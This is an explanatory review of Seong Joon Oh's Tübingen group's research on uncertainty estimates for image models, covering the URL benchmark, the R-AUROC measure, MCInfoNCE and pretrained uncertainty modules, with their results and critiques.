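# Uncertainty benchmarks and pretrained uncertainties from Seong Joon Oh's group

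## What uncertainty estimates are and how the group came to study them

An uncertainty estimate is a number that a machine-learning model gives along with its output, with higher values when the output is more likely to be wrong. Researchers usually write it u(x), where x is the input. An image classifier that labels two photographs "beagle" might give u = 0.05 for a clear portrait and u = 0.6 for a photograph where the dog is a blur in the grass.

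Seong Joon Oh's group at the University of Tübingen published three connected studies of uncertainty estimates for image models in 2023 and 2024. The benchmark *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the estimates still work on datasets not used in training, and found that they fell well short of what training on those datasets would give. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a small add-on module whose estimates transfer better. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods and found that no existing approach measured two kinds of uncertainty separately.

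The group's reasons for studying uncertainty estimates are mostly practical. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a Tübingen course first held in the winter of 2022/23. It describes a business meeting at which the other company would not plug an AI system into its pipeline without a confidence value, and assumed that adding one was trivial. Such a value lets a product search request a second photo when the first is too poor, and lets a classifier that has learned a hundred common skin conditions flag a rare one instead of guessing acne.

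Their medical example shows how to use the number in a decision. The penalty is 10 for calling a sick patient healthy, 1 for calling a healthy patient sick, and 0.5 for answering "I don't know", which hands the case to a doctor. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the average penalties are 10p, 1 − p and 0.5, so handing over the case has the lowest penalty when p is between 5% and 50%. A program that outputs only the more likely label would call a patient with p = 30% healthy, for an average penalty of 3, six times the penalty for asking the doctor.

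### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a classifier has learned to identify animals from photographs that include many beagles but no okapis. It then receives a photo of a beagle so blurred that the dog could be a foxhound, and a sharp photo of an okapi.

Predictive uncertainty combines all sources of uncertainty about a prediction. The textbook ties it to the probability that the prediction is correct, so uncertainty rises as that probability falls. It should be high for both photos, because the classifier has to choose between similar-looking classes for the beagle and has learned no correct label for the okapi.

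The uncertainty about the beagle is aleatoric, which means it comes from the image itself. More training data would not remove it, because other beagle photos can't restore the detail lost in this one. Formally, the distribution of correct labels given the image, P(Y | X = x), is spread over several labels. This can happen because the image is blurry or because the question is badly posed, as when an annotator may enter only one label for a photo of a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug on it. Neither is rare. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024), a doctoral thesis that ties much of this work together, cites a relabelling study in which people disagreed about 29.9% of the images in ImageNet-1k, the field's standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

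The uncertainty about the okapi photo is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned rather than from a flaw in the photo. Many classifiers would fit the training photos equally well and still disagree about the okapi, and a batch of labelled okapi photos would rule most of them out. Epistemic uncertainty falls to zero with unlimited data from the right regions of input space, but only if the family of models under consideration contains the true relation between images and labels. The textbook states this assumption and does not cover the case where it fails.

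A single total score ranks both photos as highly uncertain, which is enough for a program that only has to refuse doubtful cases, since it should refuse both. Other uses need to tell the photos apart. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, should flag the okapi but not the beagle. In active learning, where a developer pays people to label the most instructive images, the model learns more from a label for the okapi than from one for the blurred beagle. These uses motivate disentanglement, which means having two estimators that each track their own kind of uncertainty well and are nearly unrelated to the other kind. In real photos, the two kinds are seldom as separate as they are here. An okapi photo can also be blurred, and if the training set contains few blurred photos, the blur on the beagle is itself unfamiliar.

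### Measures

Most of the group's work concerns embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers e(x) that a model uses to represent an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Developers reuse the embeddings of large pretrained models for tasks the models weren't trained on. Recall@1 measures the quality of embeddings as the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the embedding space belongs to the same class. For example, the blurred beagle counts as a miss if its nearest neighbour is a foxhound.

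Researchers usually evaluate uncertainty estimates with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, an error) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (a correct prediction). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To compare the estimates with a graded quantity, such as how much human annotators disagree about an image, researchers use rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two scores order the same items.

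A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. This is useful, but a model that reports 80% confidence on every image and is right on four out of five is calibrated and still has an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores don't help find the errors. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the AUROC for their benchmark partly because calibration has such loopholes, and partly because the AUROC accepts any number as an estimate, while calibration error needs a value between 0 and 1. In a footnote to the second study, they also argue that nobody can calibrate a pretrained estimate for a task that is still unknown. A good score on these measures therefore shows that the estimates put the images in the right order of risk, but not how large the risk is.

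### Uncertainty as predicted loss

All of this needs an account of what the number u(x) is supposed to equal. The benchmark paper takes its answer from decision theory, by way of Salem Lahlou and colleagues: to estimate uncertainty is to predict one's own loss. A loss is the penalty that a task attaches to a wrong answer, and the ideal estimate is its expected value,

u(x) = E[ L(y, f(x)) | x ],

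where f(x) is the model's output, y the true answer and L the loss. If a classifier loses 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, u(x) is the probability of a mistake. For a model that predicts a quantity and loses the squared error, the expectation splits in two:

E[ (y − f(x))² | x ] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f(x))².

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread of the true values, which remains even with a perfect model. The second, due to incomplete learning, is the distance between the model's prediction and the best possible one, which training on more data can shrink. The expected loss is the sum of the two, so we can't tell from a good prediction of it how much each term contributes.

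Under this definition, anyone can check an uncertainty estimate once the true labels are known, because the model's errors can then be observed. The definition also makes uncertainty depend on the task. The blurred beagle is hard for a model that must name the breed and easy for one that must tell dogs from okapis. For embeddings, the benchmark paper treats where the model places an image as the decision and a wrong nearest neighbour as the loss. The definition also suggests a training method called loss prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict the model's error on each input. Yoo and Kweon, among others, had used this method before the group did. The benchmark paper tested it as one of eleven methods, and the second study improves on it.

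### Hedged Instance Embeddings and MCInfoNCE

The group instead came to the question through the geometry of embeddings. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018; published at ICLR 2019) addresses a defect of ordinary embeddings, which map each image to a single point however unclear the image is. Oh, then an intern at Google, and the co-authors replaced the point with a probability distribution. The distribution is narrow for a sharp image and wide for an ambiguous one, so that it covers the places where the image might belong.

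The network outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension. To compare two images, the method draws eight random points from each image's distribution and turns the distance between every pair of points into a probability that the images match. The average over the 64 pairs is the match probability. Training raises it for images of the same class and lowers it for others. A small penalty also pulls every distribution towards the same standard bell curve, so a distribution stays narrow only if that improves matching enough to outweigh the penalty. The uncertainty estimate takes little extra computation. It is the probability that an image fails to match itself, 1 − p(match | x, x), with both sets of points drawn from that image's distribution. The points for a clear image fall close together, so its uncertainty is small.

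Oh and colleagues tested the idea in small experiments on images of two or three handwritten digits, some partly covered, so that a "17" might also be a "47". With two digits and a two-dimensional embedding, using distributions instead of points raised correct identification of the covered images from 58.3% to 76.0%. With more than three dimensions, every method did almost perfectly, so the difference disappeared.

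It was still an open question whether the width of such a distribution was correct in any exact sense. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) answered it for their own method, MCInfoNCE, in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*. MCInfoNCE builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and unrelated images far apart. Zimmermann and colleagues had proved in 2021 that the common contrastive loss InfoNCE recovers the hidden vector z behind each image, up to a rotation of the whole space, if only one vector could have produced the image. A blurred image of a beagle doesn't meet that condition, because several vectors could have produced it.

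MCInfoNCE therefore has the network predict a distribution over z, with a centre μ(x) and a concentration κ(x) that is low when the image is ambiguous. It draws samples from the predicted distributions, computes the InfoNCE ratio for each set of samples and averages the ratios. The only information about ambiguity in the training data is which images are similar.

The proof has three steps:

1. The loss reaches its minimum exactly when the predicted distributions give every pair of images its true chance of being a similar pair.
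2. That chance depends only on the angle between the two centres and on the two concentrations.
3. Agreement on all pairs forces the angles and the concentrations to agree, and two sets of centres with the same angles differ only by a rotation.

The predicted κ(x) is then the true one, and with it the aleatoric uncertainty of each image.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The hidden vectors must be spread evenly over a sphere. Similar images must come from a bell-shaped region of known width around the reference, and the true distribution over z for each image must have the same bell shape (a von Mises–Fisher distribution). The theorem also concerns the best possible network in the limit of infinitely many unrelated images. It covers only inputs that can occur in the training distribution, so its guarantee applies to the blurred beagle but not to the okapi.

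Kirchhof and colleagues tested how well the proven result holds in practice. On artificial data with a known answer, the rank correlation between predicted and true concentration was 0.82 for ambiguous inputs and 0.64 for clear ones, where the network was badly overconfident because a finite number of samples biases the loss. Changing the shape of the true distributions lowered the correlation modestly, from 0.75 to 0.70 or 0.66. Hedged Instance Embeddings failed the artificial test, with a correlation of −0.02, and the expected likelihood kernel, an older method without such a proof, did best at 0.92.

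The order changed on real photographs. In CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about fifty human labels each, the correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.29 for MCInfoNCE, 0.28 for Hedged Instance Embeddings and 0.14 for the kernel method. So the theorem did not give MCInfoNCE a clear advantage, and even 0.29 is a weak correlation, though MCInfoNCE responded more strongly to cropping, which removes information from an image (0.68). Because the theoretical result carried over so poorly to real images, the obvious next step was to build a common test on real datasets.

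### People, dates and venues

Michael Kirchhof led the first two studies as a doctoral student of Oh and Enkelejda Kasneci, who was by then at the Technical University of Munich. Bálint Mucsányi, a master's student whom Kirchhof helped supervise, co-wrote the first and led the third. Mark Collier of Google Research joined for the second.

The benchmark appeared in 2023 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* became a chapter of Kirchhof's thesis, but the group's website, Scalable Trustworthy AI, lists no conference or journal for the paper, which has been a preprint since February 2024. Mucsányi and colleagues posted the disentanglement study that same month and published it as a spotlight paper in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024.

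On his personal homepage, *Seong Joon Oh*, Oh reports moving from Tübingen to the Korean university KAIST in 2026, and calls trustworthiness "the last barrier to the AI productivity revolution". Mucsányi is working on a doctorate in Bayesian deep learning at Tübingen that runs to May 2027, according to *Bálint Mucsányi*, his profile page on the site of the European research network ELLIS.

Kirchhof is a research scientist at Apple and now works mainly on language models. What form an uncertainty estimate should take for these models is still an open question. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model describe its uncertainty in words, drawing on everything it can write, whereas earlier methods attached a single score. Oh joined the same authors for *SelfReflect*, an ICLR 2026 paper on this problem.

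## What the URL benchmark tests and what it found

Before 2023, researchers usually tested uncertainty estimates on the same dataset the model was trained on. Galil and colleagues compared more than 500 ImageNet-trained vision models this way. Tests that went further mostly used corrupted copies of the training images, or images of new classes for which any high uncertainty counted as a success. Neither kind of test helps a developer who runs a pretrained model on bird photographs and wants to know which ones it has probably represented poorly. A few groups had tested models with uncertainty estimates on unseen datasets, but they evaluated only the embeddings. Kirchhof and colleagues built the Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning (URL) benchmark to evaluate the uncertainty estimates as well.

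### How the R-AUROC works

An ImageNet classifier has no output for most of the species in a bird dataset, so it makes no prediction there that anyone could mark right or wrong. It does give every image an embedding, and the benchmark's measure, the R-AUROC, is about errors in those embeddings. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every image of the downstream dataset and store the embedding e(x) and the uncertainty estimate u(x).
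2. Find the nearest neighbour of each embedding.
3. Mark an embedding as correct if its neighbour has the same class label, and as wrong otherwise. The share of correct embeddings is the Recall@1.
4. Pair every wrong embedding with every correct one. The R-AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong embedding has the higher uncertainty.

Suppose a dataset has five images. Three have correct embeddings, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two have wrong ones, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.9. The Recall@1 is 0.6. Pairing each correct embedding with each wrong one gives six pairs. The wrong embedding has the higher uncertainty in every pair except the one with 0.6 and 0.5, so the R-AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying all five uncertainties by 100 would not change the R-AUROC, because only their order matters.

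The argument for scoring embeddings is that a classifier working from an embedding can't recover any detail of the image that the embedding has lost. Kirchhof and colleagues find that models with a high Recall@1 also tend to classify accurately. They also write that a wrong embedding makes the prediction wrong in any downstream task, which their evidence doesn't support. That claim is too strong, because an embedding that puts a dog near the wrong breed may still be good enough to tell dogs from okapis.

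The URL benchmark measures how well uncertainty estimates are ranked because nobody can calibrate an estimate for a task that is still unknown. A developer can convert a good ranking into probabilities later, with some labelled data from the task. Kirchhof also argues against two other measures. Comparing the estimates with human disagreement requires several new labels per image for each dataset. Checking whether uncertainty rises when someone crops or degrades an image needs no labels, but a method specialised in detecting crops could do very well on this check without doing well on anything else.

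### Methods, data and tuning

The benchmark compares eleven methods from four families:

- **Baselines.** Ordinary cross-entropy classification uses the entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities as u(x), and InfoNCE uses the length of the embedding vector.
- **Probabilistic embeddings.** MCInfoNCE, Hedged Instance Embeddings, the expected likelihood kernel, nivMF and HET-XL predict a distribution in the embedding space for each image.
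- **Direct estimates.** These are loss prediction and SNGP, which attaches a variance to each class score with an approximate Gaussian process.
- **Ensembles.** One method averages ten output heads on a shared network, and MC dropout runs the network ten times with random parts switched off.

The benchmark tested each method on two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the mid-sized vision transformer ViT-Medium, for a total of 22 combinations. All were trained on ImageNet-1k. The test data were photographs of birds (CUB-200-2011, 100 test classes), cars (CARS196, 98 classes) and items for sale (Stanford Online Products, 11,318 classes). Scores are averages over the three datasets and three random seeds. The experiments took 3.2 GPU years in total. On ResNet-50, the methods added at most 0.1 milliseconds per image at inference, except MC dropout, which made inference about 3.6 times slower.

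Kirchhof and colleagues call the transfer zero-shot because they trained on no images from the three downstream datasets. But for each method, they tried about ten hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the highest R-AUROC on labelled validation classes from those datasets. They also used this score to decide when to stop training. The validation birds belong to different species from the test birds, so the test classes remained unseen. However, a user with no labelled data from the new domain couldn't tune a model this way and would probably get lower scores than the published ones.

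### Results

MCInfoNCE had the highest average R-AUROC, 0.569 on ResNet-50, and loss prediction nearly matched it with 0.568 on ViT-Medium. Even the best methods therefore put only about 57% of the pairs in the right order.

For comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on some images from the test classes and used class entropy as its uncertainty estimate. It reached 0.68, so the best transferred estimates closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and this reference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transferred methods because the reference model was trained on those classes, and Kirchhof calls 0.68 a "loose bound". Still, embeddings transferred with much less loss than uncertainty estimates. The best pretrained ResNet-50 had a Recall@1 of 0.48, against 0.54 for a model trained on the downstream data.

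In a small experiment, the researchers continued training the plain cross-entropy model on two to five labelled images per test class, which was enough to match the best zero-shot R-AUROC. For the bird classes, two images each comes to 200 photographs.

The two baselines and the ensembles transferred poorly. The ensemble result may not apply to full deep ensembles, which train ten separate networks, because the ten heads tested here shared one network. MCInfoNCE did well only on ResNet-50. On ViT-Medium, according to Kirchhof, learning the embeddings conflicted with learning the uncertainties, and the signal from the embeddings was orders of magnitude stronger.

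#### Choosing a model without downstream data

Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but these scores barely predicted how well the models did on the new datasets. Across all the trained models, the rank correlation between upstream and downstream R-AUROC was 0.09. For images of birds or cars, choosing the model with the best uncertainty estimates on ImageNet is therefore little better than choosing at random.

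The cropping test was a better guide to downstream R-AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.54. It measures how often a model assigns a higher uncertainty to a cropped ImageNet image than to the original. A plausible reason for the correlation is that cropping removes information regardless of the classes, so a model that responds to crops has learned something less tied to ImageNet's thousand labels. The test is less useful for comparing the top methods because the expected likelihood kernel on ViT-Medium already passes it 99% of the time, even on downstream images.

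#### The trade-off with embedding quality

Developers may hesitate to add uncertainty estimates if doing so makes the embeddings worse. In 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network, settings with a higher R-AUROC tended to have a lower Recall@1. Kirchhof and colleagues also compared the best setting for R-AUROC with the best for Recall@1, and found a large trade-off in 14 of the 22 combinations.

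Neither count is very reliable, because each combination has only about a dozen training runs. The two analyses also give different results for Hedged Instance Embeddings on ViT-Medium. The paper uses this combination as its example of a bad trade-off, in which a gain of 0.01 in R-AUROC came with a loss of 0.21 in Recall@1, but across all its settings the two measures rose together. Loss prediction, nivMF and MCInfoNCE each did well on both measures on at least one network, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

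### Does the measure reflect human uncertainty?

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether the R-AUROC captures more than a technical property of nearest neighbours. They used five more datasets in which several people had labelled each image: CIFAR-10H and collections of seafloor, pig, turkey and plant images. They measured how much the annotators disagreed about an image by the entropy of its labels. For each model, they computed the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and this entropy. Across models, the rank correlation between these results and the R-AUROC was 0.80.

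That is good evidence that the R-AUROC ranks models in roughly the same order as a comparison with human annotators would. It doesn't mean that any model's estimates agree with people at 0.80. In the group's earlier experiments on CIFAR-10H, the best such agreement was 0.29. The comparison also includes poorly tuned models, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among the leading methods alone. The researchers measured both quantities on the same five datasets, where many images are ambiguous. The link to human disagreement could be weaker on the bird and car datasets, where a sharp photo can be embedded near a similar-looking class.

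### Why good OOD detectors did poorly

Plain cross-entropy classification and InfoNCE were among the weakest methods on URL. Kirchhof and colleagues also tested the same models on out-of-distribution detection, where the task was to tell ImageNet images from downstream ones. Both methods did well, with InfoNCE reaching an AUROC of 0.73. Loss prediction, one of the best methods on URL, was much less useful for this task.

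These networks tend to place an image with few familiar features near the origin of the embedding space. Its embedding is therefore short, and InfoNCE bases its uncertainty estimate on that length. Near the origin, a classifier also gives nearly equal scores to all classes, so the class entropy is high. Both estimates rise for bird photographs in general, which is enough to separate them from ImageNet images. This doesn't improve the URL score, because every image in the bird test is a bird photograph and the model has to find the misplaced ones among them. URL thus depends more on aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by blur, while OOD detection depends more on epistemic uncertainty.

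SNGP and HET-XL did reasonably well at both tasks. They also did well on an even mixture of ImageNet and downstream images, where most other methods ranked about the same as in OOD detection. The downstream half contains more errors, so a method can separate many wrong embeddings from correct ones just by detecting which half an image comes from. The URL score alone would be a poor basis for choosing a method for a product that receives both familiar and unfamiliar images.

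### Later use and criticism

The R-AUROC needs exactly one label per image, but a satellite image may show forest, farmland and a river, and its nearest neighbour may share two of the three. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore defined several degrees of agreement: the two images share at least one class, the neighbour contains all the classes of the original, or a certain proportion of the classes match. Because a proportion isn't a yes-or-no outcome, they replaced the AUROC with the coefficient of predictive ability, which also handles graded outcomes and equals the AUROC for binary ones.

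Under the most lenient definition in their study, almost every neighbour counted as correct, leaving so few errors that the scores were hard to interpret. The original measure shares this weakness. Under nearly all the other definitions, uncertainty modules pretrained on ImageNet did worse than guessing on satellite and aerial images, although the ImageNet embeddings were about as good as those from models trained on such images. URL found a milder form of the same pattern. Modules trained on satellite or aerial images did transfer, including to regions absent from their training data.

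A more basic objection applies to the AUROC itself. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves that the effect of changing one item's uncertainty on an error-detection AUROC depends on the other items' scores. The proof doesn't cover the R-AUROC specifically, but the five-image example above has the same property. Raising the wrong embedding's uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves the score at 0.83. If the third correct embedding had an uncertainty of 0.52 instead of 0.6, the same change would raise the score from 0.83 to 1. Yet the two cases are identical for someone deciding whether to trust that one image. The R-AUROC is suitable for comparing how models rank a whole dataset, but much less suitable for estimating the harm from a wrong decision about a single image.

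Newer work on transfer often uses vision-language models, which can classify images into new classes from the class names alone. Researchers can then check actual predictions instead of using nearest neighbours as a substitute. For example, *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports the ordinary AUROC and the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (lower is better).

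Transfer is also difficult by these measures. *ViLU* (2025) trained an uncertainty module on a large collection of captioned images and tested it on twelve other datasets. The module's average false-positive rate was 68.6%, against 70.5% for a simple score computed from the model's output, and it did worse than that score on CIFAR-10 and the food dataset Food101. Training the module on the twelve datasets' own training images instead, which showed it the relevant classes in advance, lowered the rate to 63.1%, a much larger improvement over the simple score than general pretraining gave.

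The benchmark has not become a standard reference in the wider field. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning with well over a hundred references, doesn't cite it. The highest scores on URL's own three datasets still appear to come from the group's 2024 follow-up. In it, Kirchhof and colleagues raised the average R-AUROC by about 0.05, but the average remained below the 0.68 reference.

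## How pretrained uncertainties are trained and how well they transfer

Developers can download a pretrained vision model and use its embeddings immediately, but they usually have to train an uncertainty estimate themselves. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof and colleagues wanted to ship the estimate with the model, so that a single call returns both an embedding e(x) and an uncertainty u(x). Above all, they required that adding the estimate not make the model worse at its main task. They also wanted the estimate to work on unseen datasets, adapt to new tasks, use little time and memory, and train stably on very large datasets.

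Pretrained uncertainties build on loss prediction, which scored about as well on the URL benchmark as probabilistic embeddings such as MCInfoNCE. Kirchhof preferred loss prediction because it adapts to any loss a user chooses and needs no random sampling during training.

### The fault in ordinary loss prediction

An image classifier consists of a large backbone, which computes the embedding, and a final layer, which turns the embedding into class probabilities f(x). Loss prediction attaches its uncertainty module to the same embedding. The original version trains all three parts together on the objective

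L = L_task(y, f(x)) + (u(e(x)) − L_task(y, f(x)))².

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss, with the actual loss treated as a fixed target.

The backbone receives gradients from both terms of the objective. One set makes the embeddings better for telling classes apart, the other makes them better for predicting the loss, and the two can conflict. When Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base vision transformer on ImageNet-1k with this objective, both the classification and the uncertainty estimates got worse. The earlier remedy was to stop after about twelve epochs, which rules out long training on a much larger dataset.

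### Four changes to the training

The central change blocks the module's gradients at the embedding. The module still takes e(x) as input, but its errors no longer alter the backbone, so the embeddings and class predictions stay the same as they would be without it. Kirchhof also tried PCGrad, a technique that removes the conflicting parts of two gradients, but it didn't work in preliminary experiments. After blocking the gradients removed the conflict, the module kept improving until the end of training, and the group could drop early stopping.

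Blocking the gradients also made training much faster. A frozen backbone always gives the same embedding for the same image, so the group ran every image through it once, including the randomly cropped and recoloured versions for all epochs, and stored the results. Training the module of a ViT-Large for seven epochs of ImageNet-21k, about 92 million images counting repeats, then took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics card instead of 18 days. The shorter time excludes filling the cache, which requires passing all 92 million images through the backbone. The full speed-up of about 180 times therefore applies to repeated runs on the same cache, and training only one module saves less time.

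The last change replaces the squared error with a ranking loss. Squared error ties u(x) to the scale of the pretraining loss, which could disrupt later fine-tuning with a loss on another scale. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, had met a related problem. They trained the module alongside the classifier, whose loss shrank over time, and with squared error the module mostly followed this overall decline instead of learning which images were hard. Their solution was to compare two images at a time:

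penalty = max(0, m − s(u₁ − u₂)).

Here s is +1 if image 1 has the higher task loss and −1 otherwise, and m is a margin, which Kirchhof and colleagues set to 0.1. If the task losses are 2.3 and 0.4, and the module gives u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.6, then image 1 has the higher loss, so s = +1 and the penalty is 0.1 − (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once u₁ exceeds u₂ by at least 0.1. Losses of 230 and 40 would give the same penalty, because only the order of the losses matters.

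*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* prints the formula with the sign reversed. As printed, it would give this wrongly ordered pair no penalty and would penalize the correct order, which contradicts the explanation beside it. Yoo and Kweon's original has the minus sign shown above.

### Transfer to unseen datasets

The group trained modules for four sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800 classes, and tested them on twelve other datasets. Each module has only two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the R-AUROC for ViT-Base, where random guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, it also gives the R-AUROC for the entropy of the class probabilities from the model's own ImageNet-21k classifier.

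| Dataset | Uncertainty module | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (pretraining data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
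| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| CARS196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

Kirchhof and colleagues write that the module generalises well on eleven of the twelve datasets, which is generous for the plant photographs, where it scores 0.560. On house numbers it does no better than chance. Although the datasets were new to the module, it had already seen many of their classes. For example, ImageNet-21k includes many dog breeds, so Oxford Pets is an easier test than the label "unseen" suggests.

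On the three URL datasets the average was 0.608, compared with 0.569 for the best method in the benchmark. That is about 60% of the way from guessing to URL's reference of 0.68. The comparison is rough because the reference model was a ResNet-50, and each backbone makes different embedding errors for the estimates to detect. The new result is closer to zero-shot because the group used one set of training settings throughout instead of tuning them on labelled images from the new domains, although preliminary experiments on validation images influenced the choice of optimiser.

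It is less clear how much of the gain came from the new training method. When both methods used a ViT-Base and ImageNet-1k, the changes raised Recall@1 by 0.065 but R-AUROC by only 0.021, and R-AUROC varied by up to 0.030 between seeds. Moving to ImageNet-21k raised R-AUROC by another 0.028, but the backbone also changed to one pretrained on the larger dataset. There is therefore stronger evidence that the four changes keep the embeddings intact and reduce training compute than that they improve uncertainty estimates.

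Further changes hardly improved the average. It stayed between 0.606 and 0.611 with smaller or larger modules, with a softened ranking loss, and with half of the training images blurred or cropped. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 0.552.

### Why the classifier's entropy did about as well

The module beat the classifier's entropy on seven of the twelve datasets, and the averages were almost equal, at 0.652 and 0.648. Kirchhof and colleagues rejected entropy because the ImageNet-21k classifier has 17 million parameters on a ViT-Base, it grows with the number of classes, and models trained without classification don't have one. These are good reasons to prefer a small module in a general-purpose product, but a developer who already has the classifier gets a ranking that is nearly as good without training anything.

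A result proved by Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* makes the near-tie less surprising. One can estimate a classifier's loss by assuming that its probabilities are correct. For two-class tasks, a loss predictor can do clearly better than this estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some subgroup of inputs that the loss predictor can pick out.

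Suppose a classifier gives every photo a 70% chance of containing a dog. Half of the photos are sharp, and 90% of these contain a dog. The other half are blurred, and only 50% of these do. The classifier is calibrated overall, and its 70% prediction implies an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every photo. The true averages are 0.13 for the sharp photos and 0.29 for the blurred ones, so a module that detects blur can predict the squared error better. But the classifier could have used the same information to predict 90% for sharp photos and 50% for blurred ones.

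A module that works from the embedding of a well-trained classifier can therefore do little better than that classifier's entropy on familiar data. It can improve more if it receives information the classifier lacked, such as a patient's history in addition to an X-ray. The theorem doesn't cover the ranking of bird photographs from an unseen dataset, so it can explain only part of the result. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same argument to classifiers that may decline to answer. The better these classifiers can predict their own mistakes, the closer they come to rejecting the right cases first.

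### Does the module measure aleatoric uncertainty?

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the module captures aleatoric uncertainty and shows no sign of capturing epistemic uncertainty. This would help on new datasets, where every image is somewhat unfamiliar, because high epistemic scores for all of them could hide the difference between clear and ambiguous images.

Their most direct evidence comes from the relabelling study of ImageNet-1k, in which annotators gave some of the 50,000 validation images several labels or none. The module tended to give these ambiguous images higher uncertainties than clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.701. Its training included neither these images nor any record of annotator disagreement, so it must have learned something about ambiguity from the classification losses alone.

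The group also degraded bird, car and product photographs with blur, noise, zoom and grey boxes over parts of the image. Uncertainty rose with the strength of each change. Only zoom had occurred in training, so the module had not simply learned to recognise the others. However, a heavily blurred photo is also unlike the training images, so part of the increase could be epistemic.

To look for epistemic uncertainty, the researchers compared uncertainty scores on pretraining images with those on unseen datasets. The two distributions were almost identical, with an AUROC of 0.503 for separating them. The module therefore can't detect when a whole dataset is new, but this is only weak evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't affect individual scores. If unfamiliarity raised the uncertainty of every product photo by 0.2, and clearer photography lowered it by the same amount, the distributions would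 still match. A stronger test would compare equally clear photos of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

Tests on satellite images provide some evidence that the uncertainty modules trained on ImageNet do not measure ambiguity in general. Kondylatos and colleagues applied the released modules to images that the makers of the BigEarthNet dataset had discarded because of clouds, cloud shadows or snow. These conditions hide the ground, so the images should have higher aleatoric uncertainty than the clean ones. The ImageNet modules' scores did not reflect this, whereas modules trained on French aerial photographs gave the obscured images higher scores at all four model sizes. The ImageNet modules seem to have learned the kinds of ambiguity that are common in everyday photographs.

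### Retrieval and visualisation

An image search returns the nearest neighbour of a query from a database. An ambiguous query may match an image from the wrong class, and an ambiguous database image may be returned for queries from other classes. On Oxford Pets, Kirchhof and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.228. Rejecting the 10% most uncertain queries lowered it to 0.196, and also removing the 10% most uncertain database images lowered it to 0.163. On ImageNet-1k, the same steps reduced the error rate from 0.382 to 0.343 and then 0.307.

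The error rate doesn't count rejected queries that would have succeeded. Out of 100 pet queries, about 23 would originally fail. After the module rejects ten, about 18 of the remaining 90 fail, so roughly five of the ten rejected queries would have failed. This is much better than random rejection, but about half of the rejections are unnecessary.

The researchers selected the most uncertain 10% of images within each class, which requires class labels, so the procedure isn't fully unsupervised, although they describe it that way. A user without labels would have to apply one threshold to all images, which could remove many more images from some breeds than from others.

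They also used the scores in two-dimensional maps of embeddings, drawing uncertain images as larger and more transparent circles. In a map of six dog breeds, the centres of the clusters contained mostly typical, low-uncertainty photos. Images at the edges were often cropped or taken from an angle that hid the breed. Kirchhof also suggests using the scores to clean training data and in active learning, where a high score could mark images too ambiguous to be worth labelling.

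### Later work

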